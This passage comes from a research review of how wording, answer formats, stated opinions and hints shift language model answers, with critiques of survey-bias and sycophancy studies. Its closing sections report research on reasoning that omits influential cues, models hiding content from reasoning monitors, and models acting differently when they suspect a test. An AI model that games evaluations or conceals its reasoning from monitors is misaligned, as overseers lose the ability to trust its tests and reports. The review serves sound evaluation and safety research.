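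A model that always copied the first pronoun would produce matching pronouns in both orders, so the test would not count it. The test would count a model whose pronouns always matched in one order and never in the other, while each pronoun was still female half the time. Such a model would have no fixed preference for either person for the context to raise or lower.

The share of sentence pairs that passed this test, and so counted as contextual, ranged from 19% for Qwen2.5 7B to 52% for Phi-4. These figures are not the share of answers that changed, and they do not measure the size of the effect. A pair counted if it passed with either order of the answer options, and that order mattered a great deal. For gpt-oss-20b, more than a quarter of the pairs passed when the male pronoun was listed first, but only 3% passed when the female pronoun was first.

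The published formula also has a problem: it calculates how often the pronouns match by multiplying their separate averages, as if the two were independent. With that calculation, the difference in matching can never exceed the combined change in the two pronouns, so no pair could pass the test. The positive results must come from a different calculation. The evidence that the first pronoun shifts the second is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 19% to 52% range.

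### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have measured how labels or survey answers change when the same material is pasted into the prompt, loaded from a file, or left out. Khatri's experiment has the closest design, but it measures success at coding. *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) tests one part of the question by changing only the label in front of a statement, such as "Example:", while keeping the statement's text and position fixed.

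*When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to label documents with two codebooks. Software gave the model at most nine entries from a codebook with 12 categories, and all of another codebook with four categories. Because the codebooks differed, we cannot tell from their results what the delivery method changed. The selection left out the correct category for 3.1% of the documents, so delivery can change the content the model receives as well as its presentation.

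An experiment on the hostile comments could settle the question. The model would label the same comments without the definition and background, with them pasted into the user message, and with them in a file that a program loads automatically. Each comment would need a new session so that earlier labels could not influence later ones. The pasted text and the file would need identical wording and the same position relative to the comment, because otherwise position alone could change the labels.

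The difference between the first condition and the other two would show the effect of the information, and any difference between the pasted text and the file would be a framing effect. A file of the same length on an unrelated subject, or irrelevant text added to a codebook, would show how much any extra text changes the labels. Repeated runs of each prompt would show how many labels change by chance. If the researcher also tested a file that the model has to open on its own, the software would have to record whether the model opened it, because a model that didn't would have worked without the definition.

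A thousand comments would probably be enough for a useful estimate of how the share labeled hostile differs between the pasted text and the file. If 10% of the labels differed, with equal numbers changing in each direction, the standard error of the difference in that share would be √(0.10 / 1,000), or 1 percentage point. The 95% interval would run from about −2 to +2 points, which would rule out a shift of 3 points even though 100 labels had changed.

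## Do models show the response biases that people show in surveys?

Researchers sometimes use language models as substitutes for survey respondents. If models had the same response biases as people, researchers could use them to find badly worded questions before surveying people. Models with different biases would add new errors to a simulated survey, and the usual remedies from questionnaire design may not remove them.

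### Harmless changes as a control

Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues designed the original test in 2023. They compared models' answers to 2,578 pairs of survey questions, each with an unaltered and an altered version. Some alterations, such as reversing the options or removing "don't know", are known to bias people, and these covered five human biases. The others were three harmless changes, such as typing errors, that people usually ignore. Nine models answered each version 50 times.

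No model shifted its answers in the same direction as people on all five biases, and all of them reacted to changes that don't affect people's answers. According to the summary in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), training on human ratings of answers also made the models less sensitive to the changes that bias people but more sensitive to those that don't.

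A model's answers can shift in the human direction by coincidence, so the harmless changes are the decisive control. A model whose answers moved at random whenever its prompt changed would match the human direction on at least three of five biases half the time. Suppose that reversing the options moves a model's answers by 8 percentage points toward the last one. If swapping two letters in a word also moves them by 8 points, the model is unstable, and the first result is not evidence of a human-like preference for the last option.

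The control assumes that people are indifferent to such changes. *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?* (2025) tested this by giving people and models the same classification tasks with the same altered instructions. Replacing or reformatting the labels made the answers of both less stable. Typing errors and a reversed order of labels affected people less than models. The assumption therefore holds fairly well for typing errors, but not for replaced or reformatted labels.

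Tjuatja and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 generation, so their results are now dated. Later studies have applied the same design to newer models.

### The order of the options

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) took 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs, and made ten kinds of change to the questions or the answer options. They put each version to nine models 25 times. An expanded version of the study covers 18 models and 334,800 simulated interviews. Kang reports that almost all of the models in the expanded study showed a recency bias.

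Rupprecht and colleagues measured this bias by tracking how often models chose the option that originally came first, such as "very important". When they reversed the list so that this option came last, all nine models in the earlier version chose it more often. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%, although the largest figure may mean that the model had hardly ever chosen the option before.

This pattern resembles that of Gallup's telephone respondents more than that of people reading a list, who tend to favour the first options. Although the model receives text, its bias runs in the opposite direction from that of readers.

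Rupprecht and colleagues also counted the questions on which a model's distribution of answers stayed exactly the same after a change. Reversing the order of the options left the distribution the same on 69% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and none for Llama 3.2 1B. They conclude that larger models are generally more robust, but Mistral 7B reached 68%, so size doesn't fully explain the differences.

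The measure also penalises any model whose answers vary. If a model chose between two options with equal probability, two sets of 25 answers to the same prompt would have the same split only 11% of the time. The smaller models did vary more when asked the same question repeatedly, so part of their apparent sensitivity is probably chance.

Removing the "don't know" option had little effect on several models. The distribution of answers stayed the same on 76% of questions for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 81% for Mistral 7B, presumably because these models seldom chose that option. Among people, offering a "don't know" option can change a fifth or more of the answers. A simulated survey could therefore miss one of the largest effects of questionnaire design.

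### Agreement and disagreement

Acquiescence is harder to establish because the result depends on the comparison. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) had five models classify passages from legal documents in English, German and Polish. One prompt named two options, such as "valid" and "void". Others asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed that it was valid. The table shows the results for 3,394 English items and uses "valid" for whichever option the two-option prompt named first.

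| Model | Chose "valid" over "void" | "Yes" to "Is it valid?" | "Yes" to "Do you agree that it is valid?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree that it is valid?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 59% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 57% |

In English, every model answered "yes" less often than it chose the matching option "valid", which is the opposite of what acquiescence would produce. GPT-4o called 63% of the items valid when the prompt named both options, but only 37% when it had to answer "yes" to do so. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that in English the models lean toward the word "no", whether it means agreeing or disagreeing.

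The claim about disagreeing rests on a questionable comparison. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that it is valid?" amounts to calling the clause valid, so the share of "no" answers should be compared with the share of "valid" answers to the two-option prompt. Braun instead compares it with the share of "void" answers. In every model, "no" was less common than "valid" had been. GPT-4o answered "no" to the disagree question for 43% of items, but "valid" to the two-option prompt for 63%. The models therefore moved away from "valid" under every wording, even when this meant answering "yes".

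This could be a tendency to reject statements, but the two-option prompt may have been biased toward "valid". It always named "valid" first, so a preference for the first option would have inflated the share of "valid" answers. Braun also found that correct rejections often increased more than wrong ones under the yes-or-no wordings, which is consistent with such a bias.

Comparing a statement with its reverse, as Schuman and Presser did in their question about crime, avoids the problem. Without acquiescence, the shares of "yes" to the agree and disagree questions should add up to 100%. In English, they add up to between 120% and 130% for four of the five models and to 98% for GPT-4o, compared with 116.4% for the people in Schuman and Presser's experiment. By this test, four models do show acquiescence in English, at least as much as people do. The Polish sums exceed 100% for all five models,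 and the German sums for only two.

Some of the excess may come from confusion, since answering "no" to "Do you disagree?" creates a double negative. Braun also tested only legal texts, with only one phrasing of each kind. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no", so researchers cannot assume which answer an untested model favours.

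Personality questionnaires deal with acquiescence by mixing forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of a trait, with reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) used this design to separate trait from bias in 56 models. In its additive account, the score on forward-keyed items is the trait plus the bias, and the score on reverse-keyed items, once recoded, is the trait minus the bias. The difference between the two scores is therefore twice the bias.

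Suppose a model rates both "I talk a lot" and "I am quiet" as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The scores are 0.75 and 0.25 after both ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the second is reversed. The estimated trait is 0.5, the middle of the scale, and the bias is 0.25. If the questionnaire had contained only forward-keyed items, the model would have been scored as talkative.

The study concludes that the models' answers appear consistent because of response bias rather than any underlying trait. On a 300-item personality test, leaving out reverse-keyed items that contain a negation hardly changed the relation between forward and reverse scores, so trouble with negation does not explain the result. Averaging equal numbers of forward and reverse items would cancel a constant bias, but it wouldn't show that the model has a trait to measure.

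### Scales and answer formats

A researcher can reverse a rating scale in two ways. Rupprecht and colleagues print an example in which each option keeps its number and only its place in the list changes. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares models with people on the same short descriptions of situations. It keeps the numbers in order and reverses the verbal labels, so that each number takes on the opposite meaning. If a model favours the last position, its answers would shift under both methods, but if it favours a particular number, they would shift only under the second. Using both reversals would therefore help distinguish the two preferences.

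*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) varies the whole answer format. Three models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered the same questions by multiple choice, by rating their agreement with statements, and in free text. In one set of 360 questions, passages describe a man and a woman, or a boy and a girl, and the model is asked which of them fits a description, such as being bad at maths. Half of the passages give the answer and half leave it open.

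The ranking of the three models by bias depended on the answer format. Mistral 7B was the most biased under multiple choice and the least biased in free text. All three models declined to name either person more often in free text, which lowers the bias score. However, another model sorted the free-text answers into categories, and it may have counted some vague answers as refusals.

The models also tended to take a side on the rating scales even when the passage left the answer open, whereas people often choose the midpoint to express neutrality. The models' ratings for and against the stereotype largely cancelled out, so the average bias was close to zero. If half of a model's ratings are 1 and half are 5, the average is 3 even though no single answer is neutral.

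Merzlyakova and colleagues compared the models' answers to 158 opinion questions about gender with those of American survey respondents. Mistral 7B's answers were the closest to people's in the multiple-choice and free-text formats, but the furthest from them on the agreement scales. Gemma 3 12B showed the reverse pattern.

Part of this reversal comes from the scoring. For the agreement scales, Merzlyakova and colleagues averaged the model's ratings of each option, then divided each average by the sum of the averages to get a distribution. Four options with average ratings of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 would become shares of 32%, 27%, 23% and 18%. This procedure rarely produces an extreme distribution, so it can make a model look closer to a divided public than its choices would. They acknowledge that the averaging partly explains the smaller distances on these scales.

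### Near-certain answers

When 60% of respondents in a human survey call a politician honest, that percentage reflects differences between people. Many studies treat a model's token probabilities as if they were the same kind of percentage. In July 2026, Kang tested whether this works for question-order effects, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model trained to follow instructions.

Kang used 18 pairs of questions, ten of them from historical surveys. Kang gave the model the first question and recorded the probabilities of the two permitted answers, then entered each answer into the conversation in turn, asked the second question and recorded the probabilities again. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probability of each second answer that followed it gives the probability of every combination. Kang then repeated the procedure with the questions in the other order. For the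 13 pairs whose options were lettered A and B, Kang also swapped the letters.

Kang called a pair saturated if one answer had a probability above 99% at more than half of the points measured. By this definition, 17 of the 18 pairs were saturated. Telling the model to answer as an average American adult in the year of the survey hardly helped, since 7 of the 8 pairs tested this way were still saturated.

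When a model's answer is nearly certain (saturation), a moderate change in log-odds barely changes its probability. Lowering the log-odds by 0.5 would reduce a share of 60% to 48%, but it reduces a probability of 99% only to 98.4%. An order effect of ordinary size is therefore almost invisible, while one large enough to see can turn a near-certain "yes" into a near-certain "no". Both differ from the shifts of 7 or 8 points in the Clinton-Gore poll.

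When Qwen3-4B answered the questions from that poll, asking about Clinton second lowered his rating by 28 points, and asking about Gore second raised his by 46. Both effects are far larger than the human ones and in the opposite direction, but they are averages over two assignments of the letters that gave contradictory results. When Clinton came first, the two answers disagreed 56 points less often with one assignment and 92 points more often with the other.

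The QQ equality, under which the answers to two questions differ equally often whichever question comes first, held for 5 of the 18 pairs. A model can satisfy it without sharing any mechanism with people. For example, a saturated model that answers "yes" to everything never gives two different answers, so the rate of disagreement is zero in both orders.

Drawing more answers from the same prompt does not solve the problem, because a model that gives one answer a probability of 99% will repeat it almost every time. More randomness would vary the answers, but the variation would still come from sampling a single model rather than from differences between people. Kang suggests combining several personas or models, which does create a kind of population, but the resulting percentages depend on the mix the researcher chooses.

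Kang tested only one model, with 4 billion parameters, so we don't know how common saturation is. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found the opposite problem in 43 older models. The models tended to choose the answer labelled "A", and when the researchers randomised the order of the options, the answers were spread almost evenly across them. We would expect this from a model that chooses only by letter, since each option is labelled "A" equally often.

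Randomising the order of the answer options removed the models' preference for particular letters, but the evenly spread answers that remained did not reflect opinions, though they can be mistaken for them. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that the models seemed to best represent whichever groups of people had the most evenly divided answers.

### Predicting a respondent's next answer

In-context examples can give a model the answers of real people. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) do this in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, using a method they call Questionnaire Modeling. They used the answers that 192 members of the Swiss parliament gave to a voting-advice questionnaire. For each politician, the prompt contained 60 political questions with that person's answers, followed by a statement about values. The model had to predict whether the politician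 had agreed with that statement.

The bias score is the average probability a model gives to "yes" across all the politicians, minus the share of them who said "yes". If the model's average is 40% and 55% of the politicians said "yes", its bias is −15 points. The examples come from people of every party, so the influence of any one person's views should largely average out.

Haller and colleagues tested seven statements in 50 paraphrases each. The table shows how much the bias score varied across paraphrases when the model was given no examples, random answers to the 60 questions, or the politicians' real answers. It also shows how often the model predicted individual answers correctly and the average size of its bias, ignoring direction.

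| Model | Standard deviation, no examples | Standard deviation, random answers | Standard deviation, real answers | Correct predictions | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.3 | 16.5 | 16.2 | 64% | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7 | 17.4 | 14.5 | 84% | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.1 | 19.9 | 11.5 | 89% | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 25.2 | 21.5 | 21.7 | 66% | 30.8 |

The estimates became steadier in all four models. For the smallest Llama, random answers helped as much as real ones, so most of the gain probably came from seeing what an answer should look like. The 405-billion-parameter model gained much more from real answers than from random ones, which suggests it used them to work out each politician's position.

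It is less clear what the score measures. A model that predicted everyone perfectly would have a bias of zero, whatever opinions it would give if asked. A model that cannot follow the examples may answer "no" to most statements and so appear to oppose them. The smallest Llama and GPT-3.5 did little better than always guessing the more common answer, which would have been right 62% of the time on average.

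For example, 70% of the politicians disagreed that a child does best when one parent stays at home. The two smaller Llama models predicted exactly 70% of the answers correctly and underestimated agreement by 29 and 27 points, as they would if they predicted "no" for nearly everyone. The largest Llama was right 90% of the time, and its bias was only 2 points. The largest model could have a more neutral view of parenting, but a simpler explanation is that it is better at predicting politicians' answers.

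Across models and statements, more accurate predictions were associated with smaller biases (correlation −0.63). Haller and colleagues acknowledge that their bias score cannot be fully separated from accuracy, and that answers given without examples may reflect a model's own leanings more directly. But those answers varied by 23 to 30 points between paraphrases, so they may not reflect a stable view.

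Questionnaire Modeling is best understood as a test of whether a model misjudges a population in a consistent direction, which researchers need to know before simulating respondents. It is weaker evidence about the opinions a chatbot would express to users, who do not normally begin with 60 answered questions. Members of parliament are also probably easier to predict than the public, because they tend to follow party lines.

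### How close is a model to a population?

Studies that compare models with whole countries have a similar measurement problem. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey. The models gave either only a number or a justification followed by a number. Libovický either took the most probable token at each step (greedy decoding) or drew many random samples.

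The main measure was the squared difference between the model's average answer and a country's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. This difference was 0.009 between the United States and the United Kingdom and 0.069 between Germany and Iran. When Mistral justified its answers, its difference from Americans was 0.022 with random sampling and 0.188 with greedy decoding. Changing the decoding method therefore moved the model from about as close to Americans as another Western country to almost three times as far from them as Germans are from Iranians.

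Random sampling has a built-in advantage on this measure, because averaging can make a model look typical even when none of its individual answers is. Suppose the human average is 0.6 and the model answers 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Its average is 0.5, so the squared difference is 0.01. The squared difference for a single answer would be 0.36 if the answer were 0 and 0.16 if it were 1.

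Libovický also examined whether models' answers to different questions correlate as people's do. For example, someone who wants religion to play a larger role in society may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlation between every pair of questions, across people for the survey and across repeated conversations for the models, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. This distance was 0.64 to 0.95 between countries. It was 1.62 for Mistral in the setting where its average answers were closest to those of Americans.

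Mistral's answers were more strongly correlated with one another than people's are. This may be partly because each conversation contained the entire questionnaire, so the model could base later answers on all its earlier ones. A human respondent remembers some earlier answers but does not have all of them to refer to. Libovický recommends asking for a justification, drawing dozens of samples and reporting several measures together.

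In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) found a similar conflict between measures when they tried to make a small model, Phi-3, answer like particular groups. They either described the group in the prompt or used versions of the model trained on text written by the group's members. The trained versions came closer to people's answers on individual questions, while the descriptions did slightly better on the correlations between questions. Neither method reproduced the human correlations well. Correlations matter even when the percentages for each question are right. If half of a population supports each of two policies, the share that supports both could be anything from none to half, depending on the correlation.

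## Do hints, stated opinions and signs of a test change the answer?

A researcher asking a model whether the comment "Did you even open the article?" is hostile can suggest an answer by asking "This comment is hostile, right?" or by stating an opinion, as in "I think this comment is hostile." The researcher can also give a sign of a test by mentioning that the comment belongs to a content moderation benchmark.

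Hints, stated opinions and signs of a test may change an answer for different reasons. A hint may name an answer, which invites the model to confirm it, or take the answer for granted, as "Why is this comment hostile?" does. A stated opinion may change an answer through sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user. A sign of a test may lead a model to give the answer the tester seems to want.

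Some of this movement is reasonable, because people who state a view often know something. If a user judges such comments correctly 70% of the time, their opinion should shift the log-odds by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. When this user says "not hostile", the probability of "yes" should fall from 57% to 37% for the borderline comment with evidence of +0.3, which changes the label. For the clear comment with evidence of +2.0, it should fall only from 88% to 76%, which keeps the label the same. "Are you sure?" gives much less information. The presence of a test gives no information about the comment, although the test's stated purpose could help the model apply the right definition.

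### Questions that name an answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested the first cue on 756 cases from law, finance, medicine and simulated robotics. A language model drafted the wordings, and experts approved them and set the correct answers. In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a national chain and asks how to file the claim. The neutral question is which of four categories the case belongs to. In other versions, the question is whether it is a courts question, which is right, or a consumer question, which is wrong.

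Nine open models answered without reasoning first. On neutral multiple-choice questions, they scored between 55% and 62%. Their scores changed as follows when the question named an answer without giving a reason.

| Model | Question names the right answer | Question names a wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% | 60 points |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 55% | 19 points |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 29% | 60 points |
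| Gemma 3 12B | 85% | 41% | 43 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% | 34 points |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 80% | 44% | 36 points |
| Phi-4 14B | 70% | 55% | 15 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 50 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 6 points |

The gap shrinks with size in every family. The larger models score lower when the question names the right answer, probably because they agree less readily rather than because they know less about the cases. A model that agreed with everything would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, so agreeing less readily lowers the first score and raises the second.

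Kim and colleagues also gave the models a reason that favoured a wrong answer, and accuracy was 67% to 85%, higher than on the neutral questions. They conclude that framing a question harms accuracy more than giving a misleading reason does. But their printed legal example of this condition attaches the misleading reason to the right category, so the question still names the right answer. If the multiple-choice versions do the same, the high scores may simply be another effect of naming the right answer.

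With yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 52% to 61%, and no model answered every version of even one case correctly. The second result is partly because the measure is strict. Each case has about 63 yes-or-no versions, so a model that got each one right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right in only 4% of cases. The marking is also debatable when a question gives the wrong reason for the right category. The answer key requires "no", but a careful reader could judge only the category and answer "yes".

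The averages are more worrying, because several models scored only slightly above 50%. A model that always said "yes" would score 50%, since half of the versions are negated ("This is not a courts question, correct?"), which reverses the right answer.

### Favourable and unfavourable wording

Valence framing means asking about the same subject in favourable or unfavourable terms, such as "men are more rational" and "women are more emotional". *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) applied it to three fairness tests, mainly with eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters.

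Each question in BBQ, a benchmark about stereotypes, describes a short scene with two people from different groups and asks which of them fits a description. Lim and colleagues used only scenes that don't reveal this, so the right answer is always "unknown". The bias score is positive when a model's answers follow the stereotype and negative when they go against it. Questions with an unfavourable description produced about twice as much bias on average as those with a favourable one. In scenes about disability, Gemma 3 12B scored 17 on favourable questions and 44 on unfavourable ones, while Qwen2.5 14B scored 1 and 5.

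Llama 3.2 3B scored −13 on questions about good qualities and +28 on questions about bad ones, using the same scenes. A model that tended to name the disabled person whatever the question was would produce this pattern, because that answer contradicts the stereotype in the first case and fits it in the second. The method that separates a trait from acquiescence in personality questionnaires gives a rough estimate of each effect. The average of the two scores, about 7, estimates the stereotyping, and half their difference, about 21, estimates the tendency to name the disabled person. A test with only unfavourable questions would have counted both as stereotyping.

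The effect was the opposite in a test of whether models respond harmfully to prompts containing stereotypes. All eight models responded harmfully more often when the wording was favourable (1.3% to 8.8% of prompts) than when it was unfavourable (0.4% to 3.5%). Lim and colleagues suggest that models find a stereotype harder to recognise when it sounds like a compliment.

In the third test, the model makes yes-or-no decisions about people, and in the unfavourable version "no" is the answer that benefits the person. Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men by 0.22 in log-odds with the favourable wording and disfavoured them by 0.25 with the unfavourable wording. These shifts would change an even chance of a good outcome to 55% and 44% respectively.

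Lim and colleagues' remedy, also called DeFrame, has the model restate the question with the opposite valence, write a guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revise its first answer. On BBQ, this cut the gap between the two wordings by 92%. But "unknown" was always the right answer in these scenes, so a model that had only become more cautious would also have improved. On the test of harmful responses, Llama 3.1 8B's gap fell only from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

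### What a single flip rate conceals

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by the share of answers that change after the user pushes back. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) examined what contributes to this rate in eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They replayed a short conversation containing a question, the model's answer and one line from the user, then asked the model to answer again. A control replay left out only the user's line. Subtracting the share of answers that changed in the control removes changes due to chance or to asking twice.

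For the main questions, the model read 240 short first-person stories and judged whether each narrator's action was wrong or acceptable. In some replays the user stated the opposite opinion, and in others the user disputed the answer without offering another. Results from four of the models show how much the type of objection matters.

| Model | Extra flips after a fairly confident opinion | Extra flips after a mild dispute |
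|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38 points | 5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 26 points | 4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 points | 15 points |

GPT-5 mini would rank as far more sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 on a benchmark that used only opinions, but as less sycophantic on one that used only disputes. Across ten models, the average correlation was 0.82 between rankings from different opinion lines and 0.88 between rankings from different polite disputes. The average correlation between a ranking from an opinion and one from a dispute was −0.01.

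Models also changed their answers much more often when they were less certain beforehand. Huang and Zhang drew 21 answers to each story before any pushback, using both orders of the two verdicts so that they would not mistake a preference for the verdict in one position for uncertainty. The share of answers flipped by a stated opinion was 40 percentage points higher on stories where at least 4 of the 21 draws disagreed with the rest than on stories where all 21 agreed. For a mild dispute, the difference was 37 points. For Sonnet 5, the stated opinion had an effect of 92 points on the ten least certain stories and 17.5 points on the stories where every draw agreed.

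The additive model predicts the direction of this difference but not its full size. Lowering the log-odds by 3 reduces an answer's probability from 99% to 83%. This 16-point drop is close to Sonnet 5's figure for the stories where every draw agreed. The same change in log-odds reduces a probability of 60% to 7%, a drop of 53 points, which is far short of 92. A model's draws all agreed on most of the stories, so these stories contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. A low average can therefore hide very high sycophancy on borderline items, and opinions can also change confident answers.

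A model's first answer can also be one it doesn't usually give. When Huang and Zhang put a model's own minority answer into the conversation, an opposing opinion raised the rate of flips back to its usual answer by 33 to 77 percentage points in nine of ten models. What the user's line said hardly mattered. Most of these flips were a return to the model's normal view, but a plain flip rate would count them as giving in.

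The moral stories have no established right answer, so Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems in which the model tracks two counters through many steps. In these problems, a flip either corrects a wrong answer or abandons a right one. Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points after a stated opinion and 65 after a mild dispute. It did so by recalculating. Its replies showed numerical work 15% of the time without pushback and 70% to 91% of the time after most of the polite pushback messages. Haiku 4.5 mostly flipped without showing work, and after a stated opinion it gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones.

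For such a model, "Are you sure?" is a useful prompt to check the sum, and a low flip rate would be a fault. Labels for hostile comments can't be checked the same way. If a researcher challenges a label and the model changes it, the change alone doesn't show whether the model reassessed the comment.

The form of the final question also biases the answer. Huang and Zhang asked both "Was the action wrong?" and "Was it acceptable?", each with "yes" and "no" in both orders. Before any pushback, the shares of "yes" answers to the two questions added up to within 7 points of the 100% expected from models with no bias toward "yes". Pushback often lowered that total, by as much as 26 points for Sonnet 4.6, so models became more likely to say "no" to either question. In a test that asked only whether the action was wrong, half of that shift, or 13 points, would look like a move toward "acceptable".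 With yes-or-no answers, the correlation between the opinion and dispute rankings also rose from about zero to 0.65, but only to 0.34 when they counted just the flips that required a "yes". Some of the apparent agreement between the two kinds of pressure therefore comes from a shared shift toward "no".

### Does the model mention the cue?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can omit a cue that influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions and wrote arguments for it. Of 426 explanations of biased answers, including answers biased by a user's suggestion, only one mentioned the cue.

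Every example in that prompt was correct, but no reader would accept "the answer has always been A" as a reason, so a model that had to justify its choice needed a different reason.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* repeated the test in 2025 with models trained to reason at length. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. They kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer and checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

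Disclosure rates are much higher in *Lie to Me* (2026), a later study of several families of reasoning models, but they depend on the counting method. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases when Claude Sonnet was the judge, and in 82.6% when the count came from a keyword search combined with a locally run model. For hints in the form of a user's opinion, the two methods differed by 43 points. *Lie to Me* also concludes that models acknowledge social pressure less often than hints that involve breaking a rule. That may be right, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the two methods disagree most on opinion hints. Models also acknowledged hints in their reasoning that they then left out of the final answer, so a researcher who saves only the answers will see fewer acknowledgments.

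These rates cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's, because the models, hints and counting methods all differ, but they suggest that disclosure is no longer as rare as it was in the study by Turpin and colleagues. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) provides contrary evidence from a different intervention, in which researchers inserted the hint into the model's reasoning itself. The inserted text reliably changed the answers. Models mentioned plausible hints only some of the time and blatantly improper ones almost never, though Qwen3-235B, which disclosed plausible hints more readily, disclosed 17.9% of the improper ones.

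A model's written reasoning can omit a cue that affected the answer without the model concealing anything, because a cue can make an answer more likely even if no step of the reasoning depends on it. If the reasoning does acknowledge the cue's influence, that is good evidence that the cue played a part. But whatever the reason for an omission, an evaluator can show that the cue had no effect only by comparing answers with and without it.

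A model's written reasoning may also change when it is being monitored. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) examines this. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings, reports that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. It also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned they were being monitored.

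### Suspecting a test

Psychologists have long worried that people behave differently in experiments because they guess what the experimenter expects. Martin Orne called the cues that let them guess demand characteristics. These cues bias a result only if a participant who notices them forms a guess about the study and then acts on it. The same two steps apply to models, and most published figures cover only the first.

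Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) in 96% of cases. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it, according to 凤凰网科技. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

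A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance and argues that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 includes too little about it. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal states to look for cases where it treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. It found signs of this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. The 43% figure is closer to a measure of behaviour than the 96% figure. But cheema points out that it doesn't show how much the behaviour changed or in which direction, because we don't know what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test.

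Only an experiment that adds or removes a cue can show whether the cue changes the answer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran a small one on a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. In one of the two conditions, the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of shortcuts from 34% to 7%, a shift of 1.9 in log-odds. Fable 5.1's rate went from 57% to 53%, a shift of less than 0.2. The result comes from one task and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the difference between these neighbouring versions is large enough to take seriously.

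OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) got a different result with other models. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared the safety decisions of six models in tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what we would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured raised its success rate substantially when the description was correct and lowered it when the description was wrong.

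The two results may be compatible. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour revealed that there was a test and also hinted at its purpose, since a benchmark of "agent behaviour" with an obvious temptation in it is probably about whether the agent gives in. If so, both experiments suggest that a model's response depends mainly on what it infers about the test's purpose. The same would have been true of Orne's participants, because knowing that they were in an experiment was of little use to them without a guess about what it was for.

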